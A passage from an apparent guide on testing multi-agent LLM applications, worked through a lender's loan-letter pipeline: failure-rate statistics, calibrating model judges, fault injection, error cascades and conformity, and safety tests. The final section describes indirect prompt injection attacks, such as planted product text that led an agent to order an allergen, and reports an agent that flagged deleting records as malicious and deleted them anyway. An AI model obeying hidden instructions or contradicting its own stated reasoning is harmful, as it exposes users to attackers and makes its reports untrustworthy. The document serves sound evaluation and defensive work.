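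Some failures are too rare to measure this way. One leaked bank statement a year is one in 24,000 applications, and the lender would need about 72,000 runs without a leak to show that the rate is no higher than that. The lender would do better to add an ordinary program that blocks any letter whose attachment belongs to somebody else, and then test that program.

AutoGen's test of its safeguards was much smaller, with 1 of 70 hostile attempts succeeding. That is a rate of 1.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 7.7%. The team also looked only for text that a content filter would flag, so they probably would not have counted a polite message that persuaded an agent to send a file to the wrong person.

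In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, usually without a confidence interval. They recommend calling such a proportion an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which people easily mistake for the chance of harm in real use. They also suggest adjusting results for how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

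For the lender, that adjustment could be large. Say the developer tests 500 fortnightly payslips and 500 monthly ones, and finds error rates of 4% and 0.2%. The raw average is 2.1%, which suggests 42 errors a month. But only 200 of the 2,000 monthly applicants are paid fortnightly. If the rest are paid monthly, the expected rate is

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%,

or about 12 errors a month. Eight of those would fall on the 200 people paid fortnightly, so their group still fails its own pass mark.

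### Count cases, not runs

All of this assumes that the 300 runs are 300 different cases. Running 30 payslips ten times each would also give 300 runs, but the developer would learn much less from them. An agent that can read a particular payslip will probably read it correctly the next time, and ten successes on it are no evidence of how the agent handles a format that isn't in the test.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that a set of repeated runs is worth:

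effective cases = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *N* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number of runs per case. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results are when the same case is run again. When it is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new case, and when it is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 cases run once each. Even if no run fails, the true failure rate could still be above 5%, or above 9% if the correlation is 1.

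If no run fails, every result is the same, so the developer can't estimate the correlation. The cautious choice is then to count only the distinct cases.

Variations on a case are more informative than exact repeats. In the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, failures on related questions had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20. Changing the employer's name, the layout or the order of the lines on a payslip is therefore an easy way to learn more from a test.

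Most of the budget should go on different cases. The lender might run 600 payslips once for each pay period, then choose 50 of them and run each ten times to see how much the results vary. To calculate an interval, the developer can repeatedly draw cases at random, keeping all the runs of each case together, and see how much the failure rate changes. This method is called a clustered bootstrap, and Kelly and colleagues used it with whole families of questions. The same limits apply to differences between groups of applicants, where each group has fewer cases than the full test.

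### Score with rules where possible

A program with fixed rules, a person or a model judge can score a transcript. Rules are cheap and give the same answer every time, but they only work when the developer can say exactly what counts as a failure. People can recognise an insulting letter without an exact definition, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes disagree. Model judges can read thousands of transcripts quickly but, according to Reid and colleagues, have the usual weaknesses of language models, including made-up facts and bias.

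The lender can score most of its plan with rules, because a program can count nearly everything the plan measures. Only the tone of the letters needs a reader. The rules should be based on what the agents did, not on their explanations, because an agent's stated reasons may not match its actions.

Testers also have to decide how to score a run that crashes. Kelly and colleagues count an empty answer as a failure because they measure reliability. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents carry out harmful professional tasks, instructs its judge to count an unfinished task as safe. Each rule suits its purpose, but if the lender used SafePro's rule for every test, an application that crashed on every payslip would get a perfect safety score.

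A poorly designed judge can miss nearly all defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of 100 conversations, the agent's automated quality check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Many of these involved several turns, such as an item appearing in the basket that the customer hadn't ordered.

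The judge flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or baskets. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. Those scores didn't affect whether a conversation failed, because the pass/fail check covered only crashes and a few fixed rules.

The lender can avoid the first problem by giving its judge a category for every hazard it scores. The developer can find the second by planting a few obviously bad letters and checking that each one appears as a failure in the final report. The judge also has to see the applicant's documents, which the lender's reviewer never sees.

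### Calibrate a model judge against people

A judge can pass a bad letter or flag a good one. Its sensitivity is the share of bad letters that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good letters that it passes. To measure both, people label a sample of letters and the developer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The people shouldn't see the verdicts before labelling. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this flaw in its own method, where the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and could have biased the human labels towards it.

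The judge's observed failure rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

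Suppose the lender's judge flags 8% of letters, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate of bad letters is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%. At that rate, 40 of every 1,000 letters are bad. The judge flags 32 of them and 48 of the 960 good ones, for a total of 80, which matches the observed 8%. The raw figure is twice the true rate, and 60% of the flags are false alarms. The correction fixes the rate but doesn't identify which letters are bad.

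Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the lender measured those rates on 200 good letters and 100 bad ones, the interval for the corrected 4% runs from zero to about 8%. Labelling 1,000 good letters narrows it to between about 1% and 7%. The extra good letters help because most letters in the test are good, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the result. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each type and using the results to decide which type to label more of.

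Bad letters may be hard to find, so the developer will probably have to write some. The calibration sample can contain a larger share of bad letters than the real output, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. But invented insults may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. A judge with a specificity of 95% should flag about 50 of every 1,000 perfect letters. If it flags only 30, the formula gives a negative failure rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the specificity for that catalogue was estimated from only three labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula also doesn't help when a check never flags anything, because a count of zero leaves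 nothing to correct.

A corrected rate from such a judge could not confirm that the letters follow the lender's rule that no letter may insult an applicant. The developer can instead use the judge to sort the letters. People then read every letter it flags and a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses.

Comparing two versions of an application is even riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined what happens when developers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct its scores for another model. On a set of biology questions, the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The judges assessed one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. In a simulation with a similar gap in judge accuracy, correcting the scores made the comparison less accurate than using the raw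 scores. If the lender uses a judge to compare its four agents with the single-agent baseline, people need to label letters from both systems.

Calibration also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues advise repeating it whenever the tasks, topology, agents' models or judge's model changes.

### Agreement between judges does not prove accuracy

Even the wording of the judge's instructions can affect the score. Weng and colleagues took up to 500 recorded agent runs from two public collections and asked each judge whether the agent had followed a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. Three people checked each rewrite for six kinds of change, such as a different scope or a new exception.

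When Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 6.4% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 6.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 9.1%. These changes are in addition to those that occurred when the same request was repeated. The effect on GPT-5.4-mini was smaller. The judges also responded to the policy's content. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

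Those four are small, cheap models of the kind developers often use for automated scoring. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, gave different verdicts on identical requests about 6% of the time, and rewording the instructions did not increase that rate. The lender should therefore keep the wording of its judge's instructions unchanged, as well as the model version, and calibrate the judge with exactly that wording. Trying one reordered version of the instructions would show how much the layout matters.

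A second judge would expose some doubtful cases, since pairs of the small models in the same study agreed on between 63% and 88% of verdicts. Zhou and colleagues used agreement between judges to support their scores. They gave agents 275 professional tasks that each contained a harmful request, such as playing down a client's legal risks in a memo. Three models ran as agents, and the same three judged all the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each judge rated each agent unsafe.

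| Agent | Judged by GPT-5-mini | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6 | 63.8 | 57.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3 | 69.5 | 68.0 |

All three judges ranked the agents in the same order. Zhou and colleagues treat this as evidence that the scoring is reliable and report no sign that judges favoured their own models. The ranking is useful for choosing between the three agents, but a pass mark depends on the unsafe rate itself, and the judges differ on that by up to 8 points. The largest gap is for the GPT-5-mini agent, which received its lowest unsafe rate when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

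The comparison also contains no human labels, so it can't show which judge is closest to the truth, or whether all three make the same mistakes. Judges that receive the same incomplete information will often agree on the wrong answer. If the lender gave three judges the care worker's record, the lending rules and the refusal letter, all three would probably approve the letter, because none of them would have seen that the payslip covers two weeks.

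## Robustness tests for faults, changed inputs and errors that spread between agents

A robustness test breaks part of an application on purpose (fault injection), or changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter, and measures the effect on the result. Records of past failures in multi-agent systems help developers choose which faults to inject.

### What fails in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a catalogue of observed failures. Six expert annotators read 150 transcripts without a fixed list of failures and named the patterns they found. They refined the definitions until their independent labels reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks, including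 AutoGen. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77, so the shares below partly reflect one model's judgement.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
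| Verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of all the failures found, and one transcript can contain several, so they don't measure how often a run fails. Some papers still use older figures. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the three groups as about 42%, 37% and 21%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites Cemri and colleagues for failure rates of 41% to 87% "in production", but those rates come from benchmarks.

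Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. The first, ChatDev, simulates a software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. It initially completed 25% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised that to 34.4%. A new structure, which sent work back until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, raised it to 40.6%. The second was a mathematics system built on AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised its accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a new team structure raised it only to 85.5%. Both kinds of repair are worth trying, although ChatDev still failed most of its tasks with the new structure.

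Researchers have since applied MAST to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examines Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and finds that incorrect verification separates failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, compared with 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov worked with Claude Opus 4.6. These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are more useful for choosing tests than for predicting results.

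Some failure modes also depend on how the agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that losing the history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps occur only when agents share a process, not when each agent keeps its own context. These three make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. The lender's agents pass records down a chain, so its developer can prioritize verification and missing information.

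### Six changes to test

The developer runs a set of cases normally, then reruns them with one thing changed. Testing one change at a time lets the developer tell what caused a difference.

| Change | Example at the lender | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword prompts and inputs | A payslip says "take-home pay" where it said "net pay" | Decisions differ no more often than when the developer repeats an unchanged case |
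| Remove or delay a tool | The credit database returns an error, an empty list, or an answer after two minutes | The case waits or goes to staff |
| Drop or garble a message | The record reaches the assessor without the pay period | The assessor asks for it or stops |
| Replace an agent with a faulty one | The assessor ignores one lending rule | The reviewer flags the proposal |
| Swap a model version | The intake agent runs on the supplier's newer model | Every pass mark still holds |
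| Lengthen the task | An applicant uploads 40 pages of statements in three batches | The error rate stays the same as on short applications |

Someone has to check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. The test then needs no answer key, because the correct result is the same for both wordings.

The empty list is the worst of the tool faults because, unlike an error message, it doesn't show the agent that something went wrong. If a broken credit database returns an empty list, the result looks the same as one for an applicant with no debts, and the assessor may then approve a loan the applicant can't afford.

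For every change, the developer records four measures. The loss of task success is

loss = *S*₀ − *S*₁,

where *S*₀ is the share of cases that end correctly in normal runs and *S*₁ is the share with the fault. The catch rate is the share of upstream errors that a later agent corrects or flags. If the developer adds a remedy and success rises to *S*₂, the recovery is

recovery = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / (*S*₀ − *S*₁).

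Cost covers extra model calls, waiting time and cases sent to staff.

Measuring only the success rate can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the credit database is down for 100 applications. One version of the lender's software stops every time and completes none. Another carries on and sends 70 correct letters and 30 wrong ones. The second has the higher success rate, but the first has caused no harm beyond a delay. The developer should therefore separately count correct letters, cases stopped and sent to staff, and wrong letters.

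The amount of human review matters most in the model swap, because two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For agent and clinician together to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. With the lender's 2,000 applications a month, the same gap would mean 192 more reviews a month for GPT-5.4.

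### Choosing faults that are hard to spot

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, developed two ways of injecting faults. One rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but makes subtle mistakes. The other intercepts the agent's messages and inserts errors into them, which gives the tester exact control over the number and type of errors. They tried both on six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with tasks in coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

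In the coding tests, which used GPT-3.5, code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered scores more than code with broken syntax. Spreading errors over more messages also did more damage than putting more errors in one message. With three of the systems, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. A few obvious errors can even make a system perform better than it did without them. In one run, an agent complained about the injected bug, and the agent that fixed it also repaired an older bug that no agent had mentioned.

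A lender that tests with incomes of minus 50 or nine million will overestimate how robust its system is, because those values are obviously wrong. Replacing a true monthly income of 3,467 with 1,600 is a much better test, because many applicants earn 1,600 a month.

Reassuring text can lead agents to accept errors, so it is worth testing separately. Huang and colleagues found that all six systems could accept faulty code if a comment beside it claimed that someone had already fixed the bug. The lender's developer can test for this by adding "income checked against payslip" to records with the wrong income.

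Huang and colleagues also compared topologies and found that the average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones, where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7 in chains. They suggest that hierarchies do better because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer. They tested only two systems of each type, so other differences between the systems could explain part of the gap. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 9.2% and 12.1%. The explanation still fits the lender's chain, where every agent sees only one version of the applicant's income.

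### How errors spread along a chain

An error cascades when the next agent treats it as a fact and builds on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this in a chain of agents much like the lender's. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates ratios, a writer agent turns them into a report, and a reviewer agent checks the report without seeing the filings.

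The researchers changed 346 numbers straight after the first step, shifting most amounts of money by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of the errors at that point but only 50.9% in the final text. Detection fell most at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations. The same problem arises in the care worker's case. A loan officer might question a monthly income of 1,600 for a full-time job, but would see no reason to question the statement "repayments would take 65% of income".

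In a second experiment, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report when nothing checked for them. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones after every hand-off and passed on corrections cut that to 16.2%. Running the same program only at the end left 58.4% of the errors in the report. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it is done at all.

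The experiment's design partly guaranteed that result, because the final check came after the last agent and no agent was left to correct errors. In the first experiment, a similar program still recognised 67.1% of the errors in the final text, and a lender that found that many could hold back the letters. The program also had the correct numbers, whereas a live check would have to get them from the payslip and might misread it.

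Their figures contain another useful result. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors. If each check missed errors independently of the others, the share slipping past all three would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%,

and together they would catch 89.4%. They actually caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several checks will usually get a number that is too good, because an error that fools one check tends to fool the next.

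Later agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic revises it. The chains answered 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, with GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different roles. The planner's mistakes best predicted failure, and its error rate ranged from 0.8% to 40.5%.

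Reid and colleagues summarise the study as finding that later agents correct only a small fraction of upstream errors. Barrak's repair rates of 1% to 10% suggest this, but they appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to repair. The paper's other tables imply a wider range. On the exam-style benchmark AGIEval, GPT-4o made 213 errors as planner, and the two chains it led ended with about 84 wrong answers, so the later agents must have repaired at least 129 errors, or 61%. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 26 repairs out of 162 errors. The lender can't safely assume either figure for payslips, so it has to measure its own catch rate.

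### Failures that models share

The simplest reason a second check adds so little is that both checks run on the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much using different models helps. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

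Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Buying the reviewer's model from a second supplier is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, and two highly accurate models may be the most likely to share mistakes.

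These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong and leave out those where a reviewer is useful, so they do not measure how many errors a second model would miss. The lender therefore has to measure how often the reviewer catches errors on payslips that its own intake agent misread. That rate may be lower than the reviewer's general accuracy suggests, because payslips that confuse one model are often hard for another.

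### Giving in to a mistaken majority

Agents can also make one another's answers worse through conformity, in which an agent abandons its own answer because others agree on a different one. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted psychological experiments on people and found some conformity in every model they tested, and more when the model was unsure of its first answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark for measuring conformity.

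In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested whether agents change their minds only when the others are right, using four open-weight models and seven sets of questions. Each model answered, saw invented answers attributed to its peers, and answered again. When the peers agreed with each other, models gave up right answers much more easily than wrong ones. Labelling a peer as an authority made models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not it was correct.

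Model size makes a large difference to how often agents adopt their peers' errors. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), small models (up to 4 billion parameters) went along with a wrong answer from seven peers 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for large models (27 billion or more). One common remedy is to add a dissenter, as in Zhu and colleagues' Devil's Advocate method. But in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, one dissenter didn't help small models, which still conformed 29.2% of the time. Their rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers disagreed with the wrong answer. Large models improved from the first dissenter onwards. A developer who uses small models as reviewers therefore shouldn't expect one dissenting agent to fix the problem.

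The agents in the lender's chain don't vote, but the reviewer sees the assessor's proposal before judging the case. To test for conformity, the developer can plant wrong proposals and run the reviewer twice, once with the proposal visible from the start and once with it shown only after the reviewer has committed to its own decision. If the reviewer catches clearly more errors when it decides first, the product should use that order. The test also needs correct proposals, to check whether the reviewer starts rejecting those too. Renaming the assessor "senior credit analyst" in a few runs would show whether job titles sway the reviewer.

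### A hundred misread payslips

The lender's developer now wants to know how many document-reading errors the assessor and reviewer catch, and whether a reviewer that uses a different model would catch more.

The developer first needs 100 errors that the intake agent really made. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, running the agent alone on 5,000 payslips with known incomes would yield about that many. Invented errors would spoil the comparison. If a program doubled the income on 100 records, a reviewer on the intake agent's model could open each payslip, read it correctly and catch nearly all of the errors, because these are not payslips that the model tends to misread.

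The developer saves those 100 faulty records and inserts each into the chain in place of the intake agent's output, attached to an application where the mistake changes the decision. Every version of the chain then faces exactly the same errors. Mixed in with them are 1,000 correct records, because a reviewer that flags everything would otherwise look perfect. The results might look like this:

| Reviewer | Errors caught by the assessor | Errors caught by the reviewer | Wrong letters | False alarms in 1,000 correct records |
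|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no payslip | 5 | 3 | 92 | 4 |
| Same model, with payslip | 5 | 35 | 60 | 10 |
| Different model, with payslip | 5 | 67 | 28 | 30 |

The middle row is easy to leave out, but without it the developer might credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from showing the reviewer the payslip. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say this flaw is common in comparisons of multi-agent systems, where one design often has more information than the other. They tested five arrangements with the same model and tools on 100 forecasting questions, and no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

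In this example, the payslip prevents wrong letters to 32 applicants and the different model prevents them to another 32, but staff have more work. The intake agent reads 1,960 of the 2,000 monthly applications correctly, so a false-alarm rate of 3% sends about 59 correct records to staff, compared with 20 for the same-model reviewer.

Even the best version fails the lender's plan. The intake agent makes 40 mistakes a month, and about 11 of them (28%) would still produce a wrong letter. If all the mistakes concern the 200 applicants paid fortnightly, more than 5% of that group would get a wrong letter, compared with a limit of 0.5%. To meet the limit with this reviewer in place, the intake agent would have to misread no more than about 1.8% of fortnightly payslips (0.5% / 0.28). It currently misreads 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from the intake agent.

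The comparison also favours the different model because the test contains only the 100 payslips that the first model misread, and almost any other model will look good on those. Before paying for two models, the developer should run the second one on all 5,000 payslips. If it misreads 40 of them, compared with the first model's 100, it belongs in the intake agent, where Barrak's results suggest that accuracy matters most.

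### What the remedies fix and what they cost

A structured hand-off replaces free text with a fixed set of fields. The lender's intake agent would have to enter the amount, the pay period, whether the amount is before or after tax, and the page where it found these details. An ordinary program can then reject any record with an empty field. Reid and colleagues rate this among the most valuable measures against misunderstandings and cascades.

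If the 100 errors were run through the new hand-off, it would stop records in which the intake agent left out the pay period. It would pass a record in which the agent entered "monthly" for a fortnightly payslip, because every field is filled. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed-rule checks at hand-offs and matches them to several MAST failure modes, including withheld information and missing verification. But it describes the match as conceptual and doesn't show how many failures the checks would prevent.

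In Barrak's study, structured hand-offs raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons and lowered it slightly in five. In a chain of three Claude agents answering programming questions, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of that gain must have come from how the structured version asked for, validated or recorded answers, rather than from agents catching one another's errors. The planner goes first, so it has no earlier agent's errors to correct, yet Claude was wrong as planner on only 3.9% of these questions in the structured chains, compared with 46.5% when it worked alone. A developer who sees a similar jump should also run the single-agent baseline with the new format, since one agent may get most of the benefit.

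Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examines an unusually bad case in which AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework, ran on a 14-billion-parameter model. More than half of its failures on two benchmarks occurred because an agent didn't produce the required format. Larger models will probably do better, but the lender should count rejected records as a drawback of the remedy. If the program rejects 5% of correct records, staff get about 98 extra cases a month.

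A final check compares the letter with the applicant's original request and documents, to address the gap that let the care worker's refusal through. Huang and colleagues tested two related remedies on a chain of three coding agents. They told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector agent that read and corrected every message. When one agent gave subtly wrong answers, the chain's score fell from 76.2 to 43.3. The two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. However, programs are easier to check than most work, because this chain could run its code to see if it worked. The lender has no comparable way to find out that it has misread a payslip.

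*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial data-analysis product in which critic agents can veto another agent's work and send it back. Over 522 sessions with the live product, the critics intercepted more than 90% of errors before users saw them, at an overhead of 38.6%. These are a company's figures for its own product, and errors that both the critics and the users missed are hard to count. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that incorrect verification was common even in successful runs, which is a reason for caution. A final check has to pass the same test of 100 errors as any other reviewer.

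An agent may also fail to use a correction after a check catches an error. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the checks flagged 266 wrong numbers and attached the right ones, but in 87 cases the next agent dropped the wrong number without using the correction. This left gaps in the reports, which scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 when checks ran only at the end. When a check finds a wrong income, the lender should put the correct figure in the record and run the assessor again, rather than add a note asking the letter agent to allow for the mistake, because that agent could also fail to use the correction.

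Using different models for different agents is the hardest remedy to justify without a test. In Barrak's study, a chain that went from GPT-4o to Claude to Gemini got 99.2% of the programming questions right, while three GPT-4o agents got 89.0%. But Gemini alone also scored 99.2%, so the mixed chain did better because it included a stronger model. On the other two benchmarks, the best chains in the main results beat Gemini alone by about one point. Barrak puts the cost of the structured chains at two to three times that of single models. A second supplier also means a second set of version changes to test and another company handling applicants' payslips.

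### Finding the step that went wrong

When a test produces a wrong letter, the developer needs to know which step to repair. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the mistake works poorly. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. It reports that leading methods identified this step about 15% of the time in transcripts of 10 steps, and almost never in transcripts of about 100. The paper's own method improves accuracy by up to 8.27 percentage points, which is useful for researchers, but it still misses most errors.

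Unlike transcripts from live use, the lender's test cases come with known correct answers, so the developer can replace the intake agent's record with the correct one and rerun the rest of the chain. If the letter is then correct, the fault lies in the intake step. If it is still wrong, the developer also corrects the assessor's proposal and reruns only the reviewer and letter agent. Each replay needs several runs because a letter might be correct by chance. For the care worker, the first replay would already produce an approval.

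## Safety tests for hostile content, harmful requests and unauthorised actions

Unlike robustness tests, which simulate accidents, safety tests simulate deliberate attempts to make the application misbehave. They also check whether agents exceed their authority while trying to finish an ordinary task. The lender's developer should test for four problems separately, because a defence against one may not protect against the others.

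| Question | Set-up | Measure | What a defence can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the application obey instructions hidden in documents or web pages? | An honest task, with hostile text in something an agent reads | Share of attempts that change a decision or trigger an action | Honest documents get stopped |
| Does it help a user do harm? | A harmful request, made whole and in parts | Share of harmful tasks completed, fully or partly | Staff and customers meet needless refusals |
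| Does it leak data between agents or customers? | Records that contain unique made-up details | Share of runs in which a detail reaches the wrong agent or person | Agents lack facts they need |
| Does it take damaging or unauthorised actions when nobody attacks it? | An ordinary task with an obstacle in the way | Share of runs with a forbidden action, attempted or completed | Work waits for approval |

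The usual measure for hostile attempts is the attack success rate, which is the number of attempts that achieve their aim divided by the number made. The developer has to define the aim so that a program can check it. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) judge success from the final state of the test environment where they can, for example from a payment that went through. Otherwise, they use the record of tool calls. They rely on the agent's reply only when the reply itself does the harm, such as by revealing a password.

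An agent's statements about its own behaviour are a poor guide to what it does. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an agent can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from its developer. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. In a chain of agents, the hostile text can also pass from one agent to another. The lender's intake agent can't send anything, but if it copies a hostile sentence into a free-text comment, the sentence may reach the letter agent, which can. A test of the intake agent alone would not detect any harm that resulted.

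Kavathekar and colleagues tested whole systems of four agents, built with AutoGen and another framework, CrewAI. Their benchmark, TAMAS, has 300 hostile cases and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Some of the hostile cases hide instructions in a tool's output. Averaged over ten models, these attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time in Magentic-One, a Microsoft design in which a manager directs the other agents, and 56.4% of the time when the agents took turns in a fixed order. The lender's chain is closer to the turn-taking design. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the gap between the designs is more useful than the rates.

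A low attack success rate can also come from incompetence. In Magentic-One, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite followed only 4% of the hidden instructions, but it also made only 21% of the tool calls that the harmless tasks required. An agent that fails at most of its assigned work is probably also unable to carry out most attacks, and switching to a more capable model could make the same application more dangerous.

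For this reason, Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in an "effective robustness score":

score = 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*).

*S* is a safety score from 0 to 100, and *U* measures usefulness as the percentage of required tool calls that the system makes in harmless tasks. The formula is a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either number is low. It is useful for comparing frameworks, but as a pass mark it has the same flaw as any average, because a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. A system with 60 for both safety and usefulness scores 60, and so does one with 45 for safety and 90 for usefulness.

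The safety score also rewards refusals and penalises a system that continues without refusing, even when the attack fails. That would be wrong for the lender, because an intake agent should ignore a hostile sentence and record the correct income.

Attack success also depends on what the attacker can reach. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, with a language model playing the customer. In one case, an agent knew about a customer's allergy but still ordered a product containing the allergen, because an attacker had planted misleading text in the product's description. Across all tasks, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the model.

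That average combines attacks by outsiders who plant text in a product description with attacks by people who have rewritten the agent's own instructions. In the in-store tasks, planted text succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. When the attacker could tamper with tool results or the agent's instructions, success rates rose above 80% for four of the seven models.

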